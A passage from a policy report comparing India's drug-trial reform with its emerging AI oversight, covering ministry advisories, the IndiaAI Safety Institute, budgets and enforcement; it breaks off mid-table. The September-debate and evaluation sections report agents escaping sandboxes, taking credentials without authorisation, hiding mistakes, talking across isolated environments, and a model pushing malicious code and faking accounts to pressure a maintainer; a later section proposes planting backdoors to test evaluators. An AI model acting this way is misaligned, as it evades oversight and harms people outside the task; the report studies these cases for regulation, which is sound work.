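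Nidhi objects that the government has not explained which trials the sites will run or what kinds of hospital will host them, and he wants trials to take place in public institutions. Public ownership would make it easier to demand records, but it is not a safeguard in itself. VS Hospital and the hospital in Indore were both public, yet doctors at both, including the superintendent at VS, privately took money from companies.

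Vinod Shende, a health activist in Pune, proposes a cheaper measure, a helpline and online portal where trial participants can complain, with a deadline for officials to act. Insiders or local politicians exposed the trials at Indore, HCG and VS before the regulator had done much about them. The resident doctor who spoke out in Indore lost his post. Unless the complaints system also protected hospital staff, complaints would therefore come mainly from patients, who often do not know what the investigator should have told them.

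## 2023 to 2026: India's AI oversight so far

India's drug regulator has broad legal powers over trials but uses them unevenly, whereas the government is still deciding what powers it wants over AI. In 2023 it ruled out an AI law. In 2024 it demanded that companies get its permission for some new models, but dropped the demand within two weeks. It then relied on existing laws until the summer of 2026, when the minister in charge decided that India needed an AI law. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has led on AI policy throughout.

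### Two weeks of permission

In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI or any regulation of its growth. Yet around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems" (Carnegie India, 2024). On 26 December 2023 MeitY sent online platforms an advisory about deepfakes, AI-made images, recordings or videos that pass for real.

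In late February 2024, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, accused Google of breaking the rules for online platforms. A user had asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, and it had replied that some experts had described his policies that way.

On 1 March MeitY issued a second advisory. According to *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it continued the December advisory on deepfakes. The Gemini row probably explains the timing better, and also why the ministry turned from fake videos to the models themselves. With immediate effect, companies had to get government permission before offering Indian users untested or unreliable AI models, and had to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the spread of deepfakes.

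Critics questioned whom the advisory covered and whether it was legal, and start-ups feared that they would need a permit for every new product. Within days, Chandrasekhar said the advisory was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and instead asked companies to label unreliable models.

The critics had a good case. A ministry's advisory is not a binding rule in Indian law, so MeitY had no clear power to enforce its demand. "Unreliable" could have covered every language model on the market, since all of them make mistakes. The advisory also did not set out what a developer should submit, who would judge it or how long a decision would take. When CDSCO decides on a trial, it can draw on animal results, a protocol and a panel of specialists. MeitY could only have granted or withheld permission without comparable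 evidence or expert advice.

MeitY has since tried to give its advisories more force. In spring 2026 it consulted on draft rules that would make following them a legal duty for platforms, according to a summary by the law firm AZB & Partners, *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). A platform that ignored an advisory could lose its safe harbour, the protection from liability for what its users post. MeitY would have to issue each advisory in writing, state its legal basis and name the class of platforms it covered, which would address some of the complaints of 2024. It is unclear whether the rules would cover AI developers. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) reports that when an MP asked whether chatbots count as platforms under the law, the government replied that it depends on the service.

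### An institute made of projects

India signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and joined the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit in 2024, both of which endorsed the idea of AI safety institutes. That August, Carnegie Endowment (2024) urged the government to set one up. It expected companies to support the plan, because a state that could test AI systems might have less need for burdensome rules. The March advisory illustrates this, since a ministry that cannot test a model has few options between ignoring it and blocking it.

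Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke design, with the hub inside the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for computing power, models and skills. Universities, research bodies and companies join as partners and take on projects under the mission's "Safe and Trusted" pillar. They are to use Indian data in their research and take account of the country's languages and social conditions.

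The mission had already chosen eight projects when Vaishnaw made the announcement. It invited bids for more on five themes:

- watermarking and labelling of AI-made content
- ethical frameworks
- risk assessment and management
- tools for stress-testing AI systems
- deepfake detection

By late July 2026 the mission was supporting 13 projects, according to Nadkarni, an executive at an Indian technology company who follows the field. They covered bias, explainability (working out why a model gave the answer it did), privacy, deepfake detection and risk assessment. Some of this work is valuable because nobody else is likely to do it. A British or American institute has little reason to check whether a model treats a Tamil speaker as well as a Hindi speaker, or whether it repeats prejudices about caste. But none of these areas is mainly about whether a new model can break into a computer network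 or help someone make a pathogen, though the stress-testing theme comes closest.

The design has advantages for a government that struggles to hire specialists, as the drug regulator has struggled for years. A professor can work on a project without giving up a university post, and the mission can start several projects at once. But a project ends when its grant does, and testing frontier models takes a standing team that can start work within days of a company offering access, keep the company's secrets and repeat the tests on the next version.

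The government's announcement contains no staff numbers, budget or legal powers for the institute. The institute therefore seems to depend on companies' goodwill for anything they have not already released. It could still test any model on public sale, as any customer can. That would need skilled people and some money but no new law.

The institute has probably not tested a frontier model. The government sent Parliament a progress report on the Safe and Trusted pillar in late July 2026. Nadkarni's summary of what the government released covers projects, fellowships, laboratories and hours of computing time, but no model tests. The British institute tested five models within about seven months of its launch.

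People disagree on whether India has an AI safety institute. Nadkarni and the press describe it as established. But the news agency report *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (IANS, 2026) lists one among the bodies that government guidelines proposed in November 2025, nine months after Vaishnaw had announced one. Some commentators still thought India lacked one in October 2026, when Hindustan Times published *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). Both views can be right, because India has a body with that name and a list of research projects, but apparently no team that tests the most capable models. An MP could settle the matter by asking how many people work there and which models they have tested.

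### The IndiaAI Mission's money

The mission has a budget of roughly 10,300 crore rupees (about $1.1 billion) over five years. It has spent slowly. The Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, collected these figures from the government's budget papers:

| Financial year (April to March) | Budgeted, crore rupees | Revised estimate, crore rupees | Spent, crore rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
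| 2024-25 | – | – | 19.24 |
| 2025-26 | 2,000 | 800 | – |
| 2026-27 | 1,000 | – | – |

The government cut the mission's 2025-26 budget of ₹2,000 crore (about $210 million) by 60% during the year. If the mission spends all of its 2026-27 budget, it will have spent about ₹1,820 crore in three years, or 18% of the five-year total.

We can learn little about safety work from the cut, because hardly any of the money was for safety. In the breakdown of the five-year budget that the government gave the Lok Sabha in December 2024, the Safe and Trusted pillar had about 20 crore rupees (a little over $2 million), or 0.2%, while computing power had more than 40%. Split evenly among 13 projects, the pillar's money would come to about 1.6 crore each and leave nothing for the institute itself.

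According to Takshashila, the mission has disbursed over 1,100 crore rupees in computing subsidies, more than 85% of it to companies and universities building Indian generative models. Budget papers show the mission spending only about 819 crore in its first two years, so some of the subsidy may be promised but not yet paid. Either way, the mission has put far more money into building models than into checking them.

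One ministry is therefore responsible for both promoting the industry and overseeing its safety. MPs criticised the same combination at CDSCO in 2012. One ministry can do both if its safety staff have their own budget and the freedom to publish findings that embarrass it. So far the institute has shown no sign of having either.

Officials may give safety more weight in a new version of the IndiaAI Mission. Telecomlive's *Govt set to revamp IndiaAI Mission, higher outlay under discussion* reported that in mid-2026 they were discussing a version with sovereignty, safety, talent and research as its pillars. "Sovereignty" here means ensuring that Indians keep access to important AI systems and data whatever happens abroad. Safety was also a pillar of the old mission, so the amount set aside for each pillar will matter more than the number of pillars.

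### Guidelines instead of a law

On 6 January 2025, a few weeks before the institute's launch, MeitY published a draft report on AI governance that made six recommendations and called for ministries to coordinate their work. By 19 March the ministry had received over 100 suggestions and closed the consultation, according to Storyboard18's *Public consultation on AI Governance Guidelines Development completed* (2025).

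The final India AI Governance Guidelines came out on 5 November 2025. According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), they contain seven principles and recommendations in six areas. Under the guidelines, the government relies on existing laws and each industry's regulator. On 19 December, it told the upper house of Parliament that a single law across all sectors was not needed at that stage.

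In practice, the central bank would deal with a bank whose AI system wrongly refused loans, and MeitY would apply its rules for online platforms to a deepfake. The data protection law would apply if a company fed personal data into a model without a legal basis. But that law does not take full effect until 13 May 2027, so for its first 18 months the approach relies partly on a law that is not fully in force.

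Existing regulators can move quickly. In February 2026 MeitY changed its platform rules to require sites such as X and Instagram to remove AI-generated content within three hours when a court or competent authority flags it. The new definition of synthetic content leaves out routine editing and good-faith educational work (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). In early June the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, gave banks until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of their exposure to cyber attacks using frontier AI. In her July column, Nadkarni reports that officials were worried about models like Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking. The Reserve Bank later published draft guidance that would extend its checks on banks' models to AI systems bought from outside companies.

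A new AI law would have taken far longer to produce any of these measures, but they apply to banks and platforms, which use AI models or carry their output. The Reserve Bank can tell a lender to prepare for an attack by a model like Mythos, but it has no say over how the developer tests that model or who may use it. The harms the government named when it defended the guidelines, including bias, discrimination, exclusion and poor transparency, also arise mostly where somebody uses a model to make a decision. No industry regulator is responsible for dangerous abilities in a general-purpose model before its release.

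The guidelines allow for this problem in principle by recommending a review of existing laws for gaps in areas such as liability, copyright and the misuse of generative AI. They also propose a governance group, advised by an expert committee. The government set up the group in April 2026, five months after publishing the guidelines, as the AI Governance and Economic Group, with ministries as its members.

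India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the latest in the series that began at Bletchley. Modi used it to present his approach to AI under the acronym M.A.N.A.V., which spells the Hindi word for "human", and he repeated it in Paris in June with the message that AI should be for everyone. After the summit, ministries submitted about 762 suggestions for where the government could use AI. The emphasis in New Delhi moved from the dangers of frontier models, the main subject at Bletchley, to who benefits from AI. That is a fair concern for a country that mostly buys its most advanced models from abroad, but the summit did not bring India closer to testing those models.

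### The ministry changes its mind

On 11 June 2026 Vaishnaw told the Press Trust of India news agency that the country needed a new AI law, because the Information Technology Act dated from 2000 and the world had changed. His statement went against what the government had told Parliament six months earlier.

The ministry's most senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, confirmed the change on 3 July. He said existing rules had coped with deepfakes, but the time had probably come for separate legislation. He would not give a date because his officials controlled only the drafting. On 9 July he said the ministry would start consulting interested groups and drafting the legislation.

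Krishnan gave the clearest explanation of the shift in IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He argued that the United States, which had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now controlling access to certain frontier models. India was exchanging views with the European Union and with Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperates on AI infrastructure and supply chains. He wanted rules that set safeguards without stifling innovation, and warned that they would "take some time".

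American controls have made India worry that some models may be dangerous and that it may be unable to buy the best ones. The danger calls for testing, which is easier when foreign developers cooperate. The government has been more active in seeking Indian models as an answer to the risk of losing access. By July it had identified 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 for large language models and eight for smaller ones. In November, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems.

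This would protect a defence contractor from suddenly losing access to a model, or from relying on one with a hidden flaw that nobody in India had looked for. Outside those sectors, most users would keep using foreign models. The Indian models would also need testing, and the government would be judging systems it had paid for.

### The September debate

By September 2026 the debate was about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) describes agents that got out of a sandbox (a closed test environment), worked together through an outside message board and then gained access to credentials linked to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That month OpenAI also disclosed six cases of its models behaving unexpectedly. In some, the models had hidden mistakes, obtained credentials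 without authorisation or communicated between environments that were supposed to be isolated.

Business Standard reported no harm to people in India from these episodes, and the government maintained that there was no reason to slow down. But the newspaper reported that two technology executives disagreed about what India should do.

Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of AiEnsured, wanted an independent regulator for frontier and high-risk AI. The regulator would have the power to demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay a release. Lower-risk uses would stay under voluntary standards. He thought an industry body could agree on common benchmarks but could not hold its own members to account. He describes himself as a specialist in AI testing, so he might gain from mandatory testing.

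Chetan Mangalwedhe, the founder of TalentiFi-X, replied that India overwhelmingly deploys other countries' models and that a blanket law would burden start-ups and the Indian offices of foreign firms. He wanted binding rules only for AI used in decisions about hiring, credit, insurance or public services. He would change his mind if an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale, or if an AI system caused systemic harm in India.

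Mangalwedhe is right about hiring and credit. The same model can write poems or reject job applicants, and only the second use needs a regulator. His approach works less well for the incidents that started the debate. When an agent breaks out of its test environment, the fault lies in the model or in the developer's controls, and an Indian company that rents the model has no good way of finding it. His second condition would also make India wait for systemic harm before regulating models, as it did with drug trials, where it wrote the rules in a hurry and often badly.

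But Padmanabhuni's regulator would have trouble delaying a release from a company whose engineers and servers are in California, unless the company valued the Indian market enough to comply. Drug sponsors, by contrast, had to come to an Indian hospital to run their trials.

They were closer on testing. Mangalwedhe thought India most immediately needed to be able to test AI systems independently, more than it needed another set of principles, and Padmanabhuni wanted tests that covered Indian languages, accents, castes and religions. The government could start building that ability without settling the argument about a law, and the institute it announced 20 months earlier would be the obvious place to do it.

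### The consultation paper

On 8 October 2026, at the launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. He said he would ask his department to focus the paper on safety, and he singled out deepfakes. The paper was to form the basis for the regulations and also cover retraining workers and making sure that everyone benefited (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*).

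Vaishnaw said that a law alone could not govern AI and that India needed a "techno-legal" approach, combining legal duties with technical tools such as deepfake detectors. He also expected industry to take the main responsibility for managing the risks. Some reliance on companies is unavoidable because they know their models best. But in drug trials, hospitals' own ethics committees also had the main responsibility for participants, and it took the government years to learn that registering the committees was not enough.

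On 23 October Vaishnaw told a conference in New Delhi that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes noted that he did not explain what had prompted his change of position and that he gave no date for the consultation paper beyond "the coming weeks". He had already called for a law in June, but his reason then was that the old law was out of date. He also urged the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology.

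The one-month deadline passed in early November without a consultation paper. On 6 December, when the paper was four weeks late, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation and placed the delay amid global concerns over AI and encryption, which keeps bank payments and private messages secret.

The ministry's explanation is plausible. If officials wrote the paper with deepfakes in mind and models then began to threaten encryption, they would want to rewrite parts of it. But this is a weak reason to hold back a consultation paper, which binds nobody and is meant to collect advice on matters officials have not yet worked out. Models will also keep improving, so the ministry could use the same reason to justify further delay.

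MeitY's explanation also cannot account for delays elsewhere in the government's AI work. A committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. By October 2026 the committee had not prepared it, according to the Hindustan Times article *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

Four weeks is short compared with the trial reform, in which the health ministry took 13 years to turn a draft rule on registering CROs into law. But after the paper is published, the public must comment on it, officials must draft a bill and Parliament must pass it. MeitY took ten months to turn its draft report of January 2025 into final, non-binding guidelines. At that pace, a paper published in January 2027 would lead to a final text in November 2027, and Parliament would still have to vote on it.

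## What an AI evaluation institution can take from trial reform

India can start testing frontier AI models without waiting for the overdue consultation paper, and the drug trial reform is a useful guide to the mistakes a testing body might make. For years officials checked ethics committees' documents instead of their work, and companies or hospitals chose the people who judged them. But AI models differ from drugs in ways that make some trial safeguards useless.

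### Matching the roles

| Drug trials | AI | What they share | How they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Developer | Pays for the product, profits from it and knows most about it | A sponsor needs Indian hospitals, while a developer can reach Indian users from abroad |
| Ethics committee | Outside evaluator | Judges work that earns money for its hospital or client | A committee can stop a trial at its hospital, while most evaluators can only report |
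| Serious adverse event report | AI incident report | Tells officials about possible harm | A trial has a list of participants, but nobody has a list of everyone a model affects |
| CDSCO | National AI institute | Assesses risks to the public | CDSCO reviews companies' data and can refuse permission, while an institute runs its own tests and usually cannot |

The evaluator is the hardest to match to a role in drug trials. A firm that a developer hires to test a model before release is an outsider looking for danger, like an ethics committee. But it also resembles a CRO, which does the sponsor's work for a fee and which nobody would expect to protect participants from that sponsor.

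Incident reporting carries over better to AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, compares frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois that include it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says critical safety incidents must be reported within 72 hours in New York, from January 2027, and within 15 days in California. Indian trial investigators must report every serious adverse event within 24 hours, whatever its cause. AI rules should also require reports regardless of cause, because a developer that reported only the incidents it blamed on its own model would leave out the doubtful ones. The British government is also considering how to identify and report near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Developers should also disclose how many people use each model, because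 incident totals will otherwise be as hard to interpret as India's totals for serious adverse events.

### Where the comparison fails

Consent protects trial participants, but an AI model can hurt people who have never used it. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a complaint by the British MP Anneliese Dodds that the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Any real person in those images had no chance to give informed consent or withdraw. Testers who check whether a model helps with hacking or pathogens may also miss this kind of harm.

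Testing an AI model can affect people outside the test. In July 2026, the British institute ran a hacking test on Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, with internet access on and the model's safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's paper, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), describes the incident and reports no resulting harm. Before a drug trial, a good ethics committee asks who could get hurt and who can stop the trial. An evaluation institute needs someone to ask the same questions about its own experiments.

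Models also change after release. A drug is normally the same substance in the trial and in the pharmacy, so a trial result stays relevant for years. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic shut the models down. Londoño (2026) writes in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that when the Fable model returned, it had new restrictions and switched users to weaker models more often. A test of the original Fable would have been little help in judging the version customers could use in July. Testers therefore need to name the exact version and safeguards they tested, and repeat the test after major changes.

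Developers train most frontier models outside India, where Indian inspectors have no right of entry. Open-weight models are easier to examine because their developers publish the files needed to run them, so an Indian team can test one on its own computers without permission. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed models. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so a test after publication can only help India prepare.

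AI testers have fewer settled methods than drug researchers. In July 2026 the British institute warned that cheap tests may underestimate a model's hacking ability and that the most informative tests may be expensive (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Two honest evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model because one could afford to let it keep trying for longer.

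A benchmark, or standard test, can also lose its value once developers train their models to do well on it. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator and 51 groups of customers. Keeping the test questions secret brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. The researchers set many customer needs by hand and present the results as hypotheses. Still, the simulation suggests that secrecy alone will not make a test reliable.

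Evaluators can use some trial methods directly on AI. In a randomised trial, researchers could give a chatbot to half of a group of novices and test whether they plan a laboratory procedure better than the other half. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a checklist for such studies, covering how to assign people, how to stop the groups from influencing each other and how much evidence to require. According to the paper, published AI evaluations often leave readers unable to tell what the researchers did. Better reporting would cost little and would help every regulator. But randomised trials are much less useful for studying rare disasters, which may never occur among a few hundred participants.

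### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a company's evidence before deciding whether the company may sell a new drug. Proposals to treat AI the same way are several years old, and AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* collects early arguments for and against them. Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps also to develop one, while Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson opposed an "FDA for algorithms". In a January 2022 poll, 52% of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance.

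In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell doubted that copying drug-style approval unchanged would suit frontier AI. The product is hard to define, many parties may build and adapt it, and nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites their work but supports serious consideration of approval rules, once governments have taken several preparatory steps.

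*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses American licensing of aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants as a model and argues that a similar scheme for AI would be constitutional. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing controls in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs and later submit a structured case that each run was acceptably safe. Eventually they might need permission, as researchers do for some dangerous biological experiments.

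The debate became urgent in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, spoke of requiring proof of safety before release and compared this to the FDA's review of drugs. Castro replied that a model is an information product, closer to published speech than to a drug. The comparison to speech is reasonable for a chatbot that writes essays but poor for an agent that can break into a computer network.

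His practical objections are stronger. Developers replace models within months, while American safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Even a review that met CDSCO's limit of 90 working days for a trial application would use up much of a model's time at the frontier. Castro also argues that criminals could get similar abilities from models released abroad. This matters more for India than for the United States. India could stop a company from selling a model to Indians, but a criminal elsewhere could still use the model against an Indian bank.

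Londoño also opposes drug-style approval, but he thinks the White House's alternative may be worse. An executive order in June set up a supposedly voluntary testing process. The government then used export controls that the industry had not expected, and justified them with verbal evidence without publishing a standard the models had failed. Londoño concedes that a drug regulator at least follows an established procedure and must decide on technical grounds, and his opposition to such regulators makes this concession somewhat more credible. MeitY's short-lived demand of March 2024 had similar faults. In May 2026 a Lawfare podcast with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, discussed the American government's lack of clear legal authority for mandatory vetting.

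Others want something between voluntary testing and FDA-style approval. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, expected that the industry and the administration might agree on a body like FINRA, which is funded by American brokerage firms and polices them under government supervision. In September *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argued for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control. But in October Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an approval system, according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026).

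India's record with drug trials is a reason to build testing skill before claiming a power to approve AI models. In 2010 the drug regulator, CDSCO, could refuse any trial but approved nearly all of them, with too few staff to examine them closely. Approval without proper examination may do harm, because the public will trust it. The best argument for taking legal powers early is that companies may not cooperate otherwise. A right to test models would solve most of that problem, and the government could add a right to block them later, once it had staff who could justify using it.

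### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

AI developers who choose their own evaluators are much like the drug companies that collected their own expert letters. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when developers pay them or buy other services from them. In 2025 a group of independent evaluators proposed minimum conditions for their work, covering access to models, payment that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside. These conditions would help, but a developer could still rehire whichever evaluator had found the fewest problems.

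Mandatory audits abroad may run into this problem. Under a law signed in July 2026, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so auditors may start work before they know what to check against.

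The companies will hire those auditors themselves. If the auditors only confirm that a company has a safety team and follows its own written procedures, their checks will be much like CDSCO's when it registered ethics committees. The HCG committee had a written procedure on conflicts of interest, but one of its members still reviewed his own trial.

India could require large developers to pay into a common fund. The national institute would use the fund to pay evaluators, and would assign them to models. Where several evaluators were competent, the institute could choose by lot, as CDSCO arranged for its expert panels in 2014. The fee should apply only to the largest developers, because a start-up that adapts another company's model cannot pay for frontier testing and usually cannot fix the problems the tests find.

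Gadinis's worry about political control applies in India too, because MeitY would choose evaluators for models it had paid for. The institute would need a published procedure for assigning evaluators.

### Testing the testers

CDSCO cannot easily measure an ethics committee's judgement, because the right answer to an ethical question is often disputed. AI evaluators are easier to check. The institute could take an open-weight model and secretly train a flaw into it, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. It would then give the model to each evaluator applying for registration and see who found the flaw. Medical laboratories take similar tests on samples whose contents the organisers already know.

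Finding planted flaws would be a minimum standard, because an evaluator might find them and still miss natural ones. The institute could also give the same commercial model to two evaluators and compare their reports. Both methods need staff at least as skilled as the evaluators they check, which is another reason for India to have a permanent technical team.

Every report should state the model version, the kind of access the testers had, how long they worked and how much compute they used, so that readers can tell a thorough search that found nothing from a cursory one. CDSCO now registers ethics committees automatically when a deadline passes, and the institute should never do this with evaluators. If applications pile up, it can let existing evaluators continue and make new ones wait.

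### Recruiting experts who have worked for the industry

CDSCO struggled to recruit doctors, and an AI institute has to compete with some of the best-paying employers in the world. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, nevertheless credit the British institute with bringing top technical people into government for less than companies pay. Early access to the newest models probably helps attract them, and India's institute cannot offer that yet.

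In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) think India's governance guidelines are well drawn up but want experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". This applies to the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which has research projects but apparently no standing team of testers.

Many of the best candidates will come from the companies they would be testing. The AI Security Institute lists former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind in its leadership, and its chair is a technology investor. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced the promotion of a former leader of OpenAI's governance team. Former employees of these companies know where to look for problems, and the field is too small to exclude them.

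An AI institute should manage its staff's conflicts of interest with rules that leave little to personal judgement, unlike the 2019 Rules' loose wording on ethics committee members. Staff should have to publish their financial interests, give up shares in developers and not work on a former employer's models for a fixed period. The same rules should cover the IndiaAI institute's partners, which include companies. Otherwise, one AI company could help judge a competitor or a customer.

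Governments can have conflicts of interest as well. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would support a new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The laboratory is separate from the AI Security Institute, but the credits are worth up to three times the institute's yearly budget. They give the British government one more reason to avoid a quarrel with two companies whose models it tests.

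### Britain as a measure of capacity

| | UK AI Security Institute | IndiaAI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 | No figure in the launch announcement |
| Money | £66 million a year (about $89 million), plus an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | About 20 crore rupees (a little over $2 million) over five years for the whole safety pillar |
| Computing | Priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion | Some time on the IndiaAI Mission's computers |
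| Models before release | Yes, by agreement with developers | None known |
| Power to demand access | None | None |

The British institute's yearly budget is about 200 times what India's safety pillar would spend in a year if it spread its money evenly, and roughly what the whole IndiaAI Mission spent in its first two years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts the extra £120 million at $161 million. The British announcement does not give the number of years the extra money covers.

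An Indian institution does not need to match these sums to be useful. A tenth of the British budget would be about 84 crore rupees a year, or 8% of what the government set aside for the IndiaAI Mission in 2026-27. Salaries are lower in India, so the same money would employ more people than in Britain, although computing costs much the same everywhere.

Money has not made Britain's access to models secure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute cannot legally require companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. Foreign governments can interfere too. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing The Telegraph, reported in October that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. The Cabinet Office confirmed the next day that the institute was evaluating the latest models,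 after work with developers and the US government.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that British ministers added to a cybersecurity bill, which would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Companies may share less with a tester that could later punish them. CDSCO avoids this problem because sponsors must open their records to run a lawful trial in India.

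India has less to bargain with than Britain, so it should settle the terms of access in writing before it needs them. The agreement should specify how many days before release testers receive a model, whether they get a version without safeguards, and whether they can publish what they find. Testers need the version without safeguards to measure what a model can do, and the public version to see how easily people could get around the safeguards. The agreement should also cover updates, since a developer could honour the terms at launch and then replace the model a month later.

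### Indian tests or foreign results

The government could rely on foreign institutes' tests of AI models, much as CDSCO can now waive Indian trials for some drugs approved abroad. This would save a lot of money, and a model's ability to break into a network probably depends little on which country tests it. Some tests also need secret information, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments have the sensitive knowledge required to evaluate national security risks. India has its own security agencies, but duplicating foreign pathogen tests would be a poor use of a small team.

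The case for Indian testing is stronger for safeguards and everyday use. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Bhojpuri. Srinivas Padmanabhuni told Business Standard that tests should account for gender and income as well as language and caste. In Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), Lalitagauri Kulkarni argues that India must be able to decide when a model is safe enough for Indian conditions. UPI, India's instant payment system, is an obvious place to start, because foreign testers have little reason to practise attacks on it.

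Industry experts made a similar case in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026), but disagreed about whether voluntary commitments would be enough. Hindustan Times warned in October that if India waits, other countries will decide what AI safety means for the developing world.

India could share testing with other countries, accepting their results on hacking and pathogens and offering its own on Indian languages and systems in return. Mohanty and Bharadwaj describe an international network of institutes meant to share testing resources and findings. Ten countries and the European Union signed its founding statement in 2024, but India did not. Few other institutes can test models well in Indian languages, so India's results would be useful to the members.

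Relying on foreign tests is also risky, as CDSCO showed when it approved drugs without Indian trials and usually without expert advice on file. A foreign test report protects Indians only if somebody in India has read it, checked that it covers the version sold here, and noticed what the testers left out. Noticing those omissions requires experience of running such tests.

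## Making AI rules enforceable

A developer has little reason to act on a bad test result if ignoring it is more profitable. Enforcement is credible when a company expects officials to find a breach and to make it cost more than the company gains. A rough check is to multiply the chance of detection by the penalty and compare the result with the gain:

**Probability of detection × penalty > gain from the breach**

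If officials catch one breach in ten and the fine is $1 million, a breach costs $100,000 on average. A company that cared only about money would break the rule whenever it stood to gain more than that.

### What a breach would cost in New York

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets numerical thresholds and penalties. It defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (New York State Senate, *§ 1420. Definitions*, 2026). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *§ 1427. Violations*, 2026). Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident and breaking the company's own safety framework.

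A developer at the threshold earns about $42 million a month. Suppose its framework requires a month of testing before each release, and it skips the testing to launch a new model a month early. If we assume the model adds a tenth to its revenue, the early launch brings in about $4.2 million. If we also assume the attorney general has a 25% chance of finding out, the expected fine is $250,000, about 6% of the gain. Even certain detection would not deter this developer, because the full $1 million fine is less than a quarter of the gain.

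| | Maximum fine | Expected cost at 25% detection | Revenue it equals, for a developer at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
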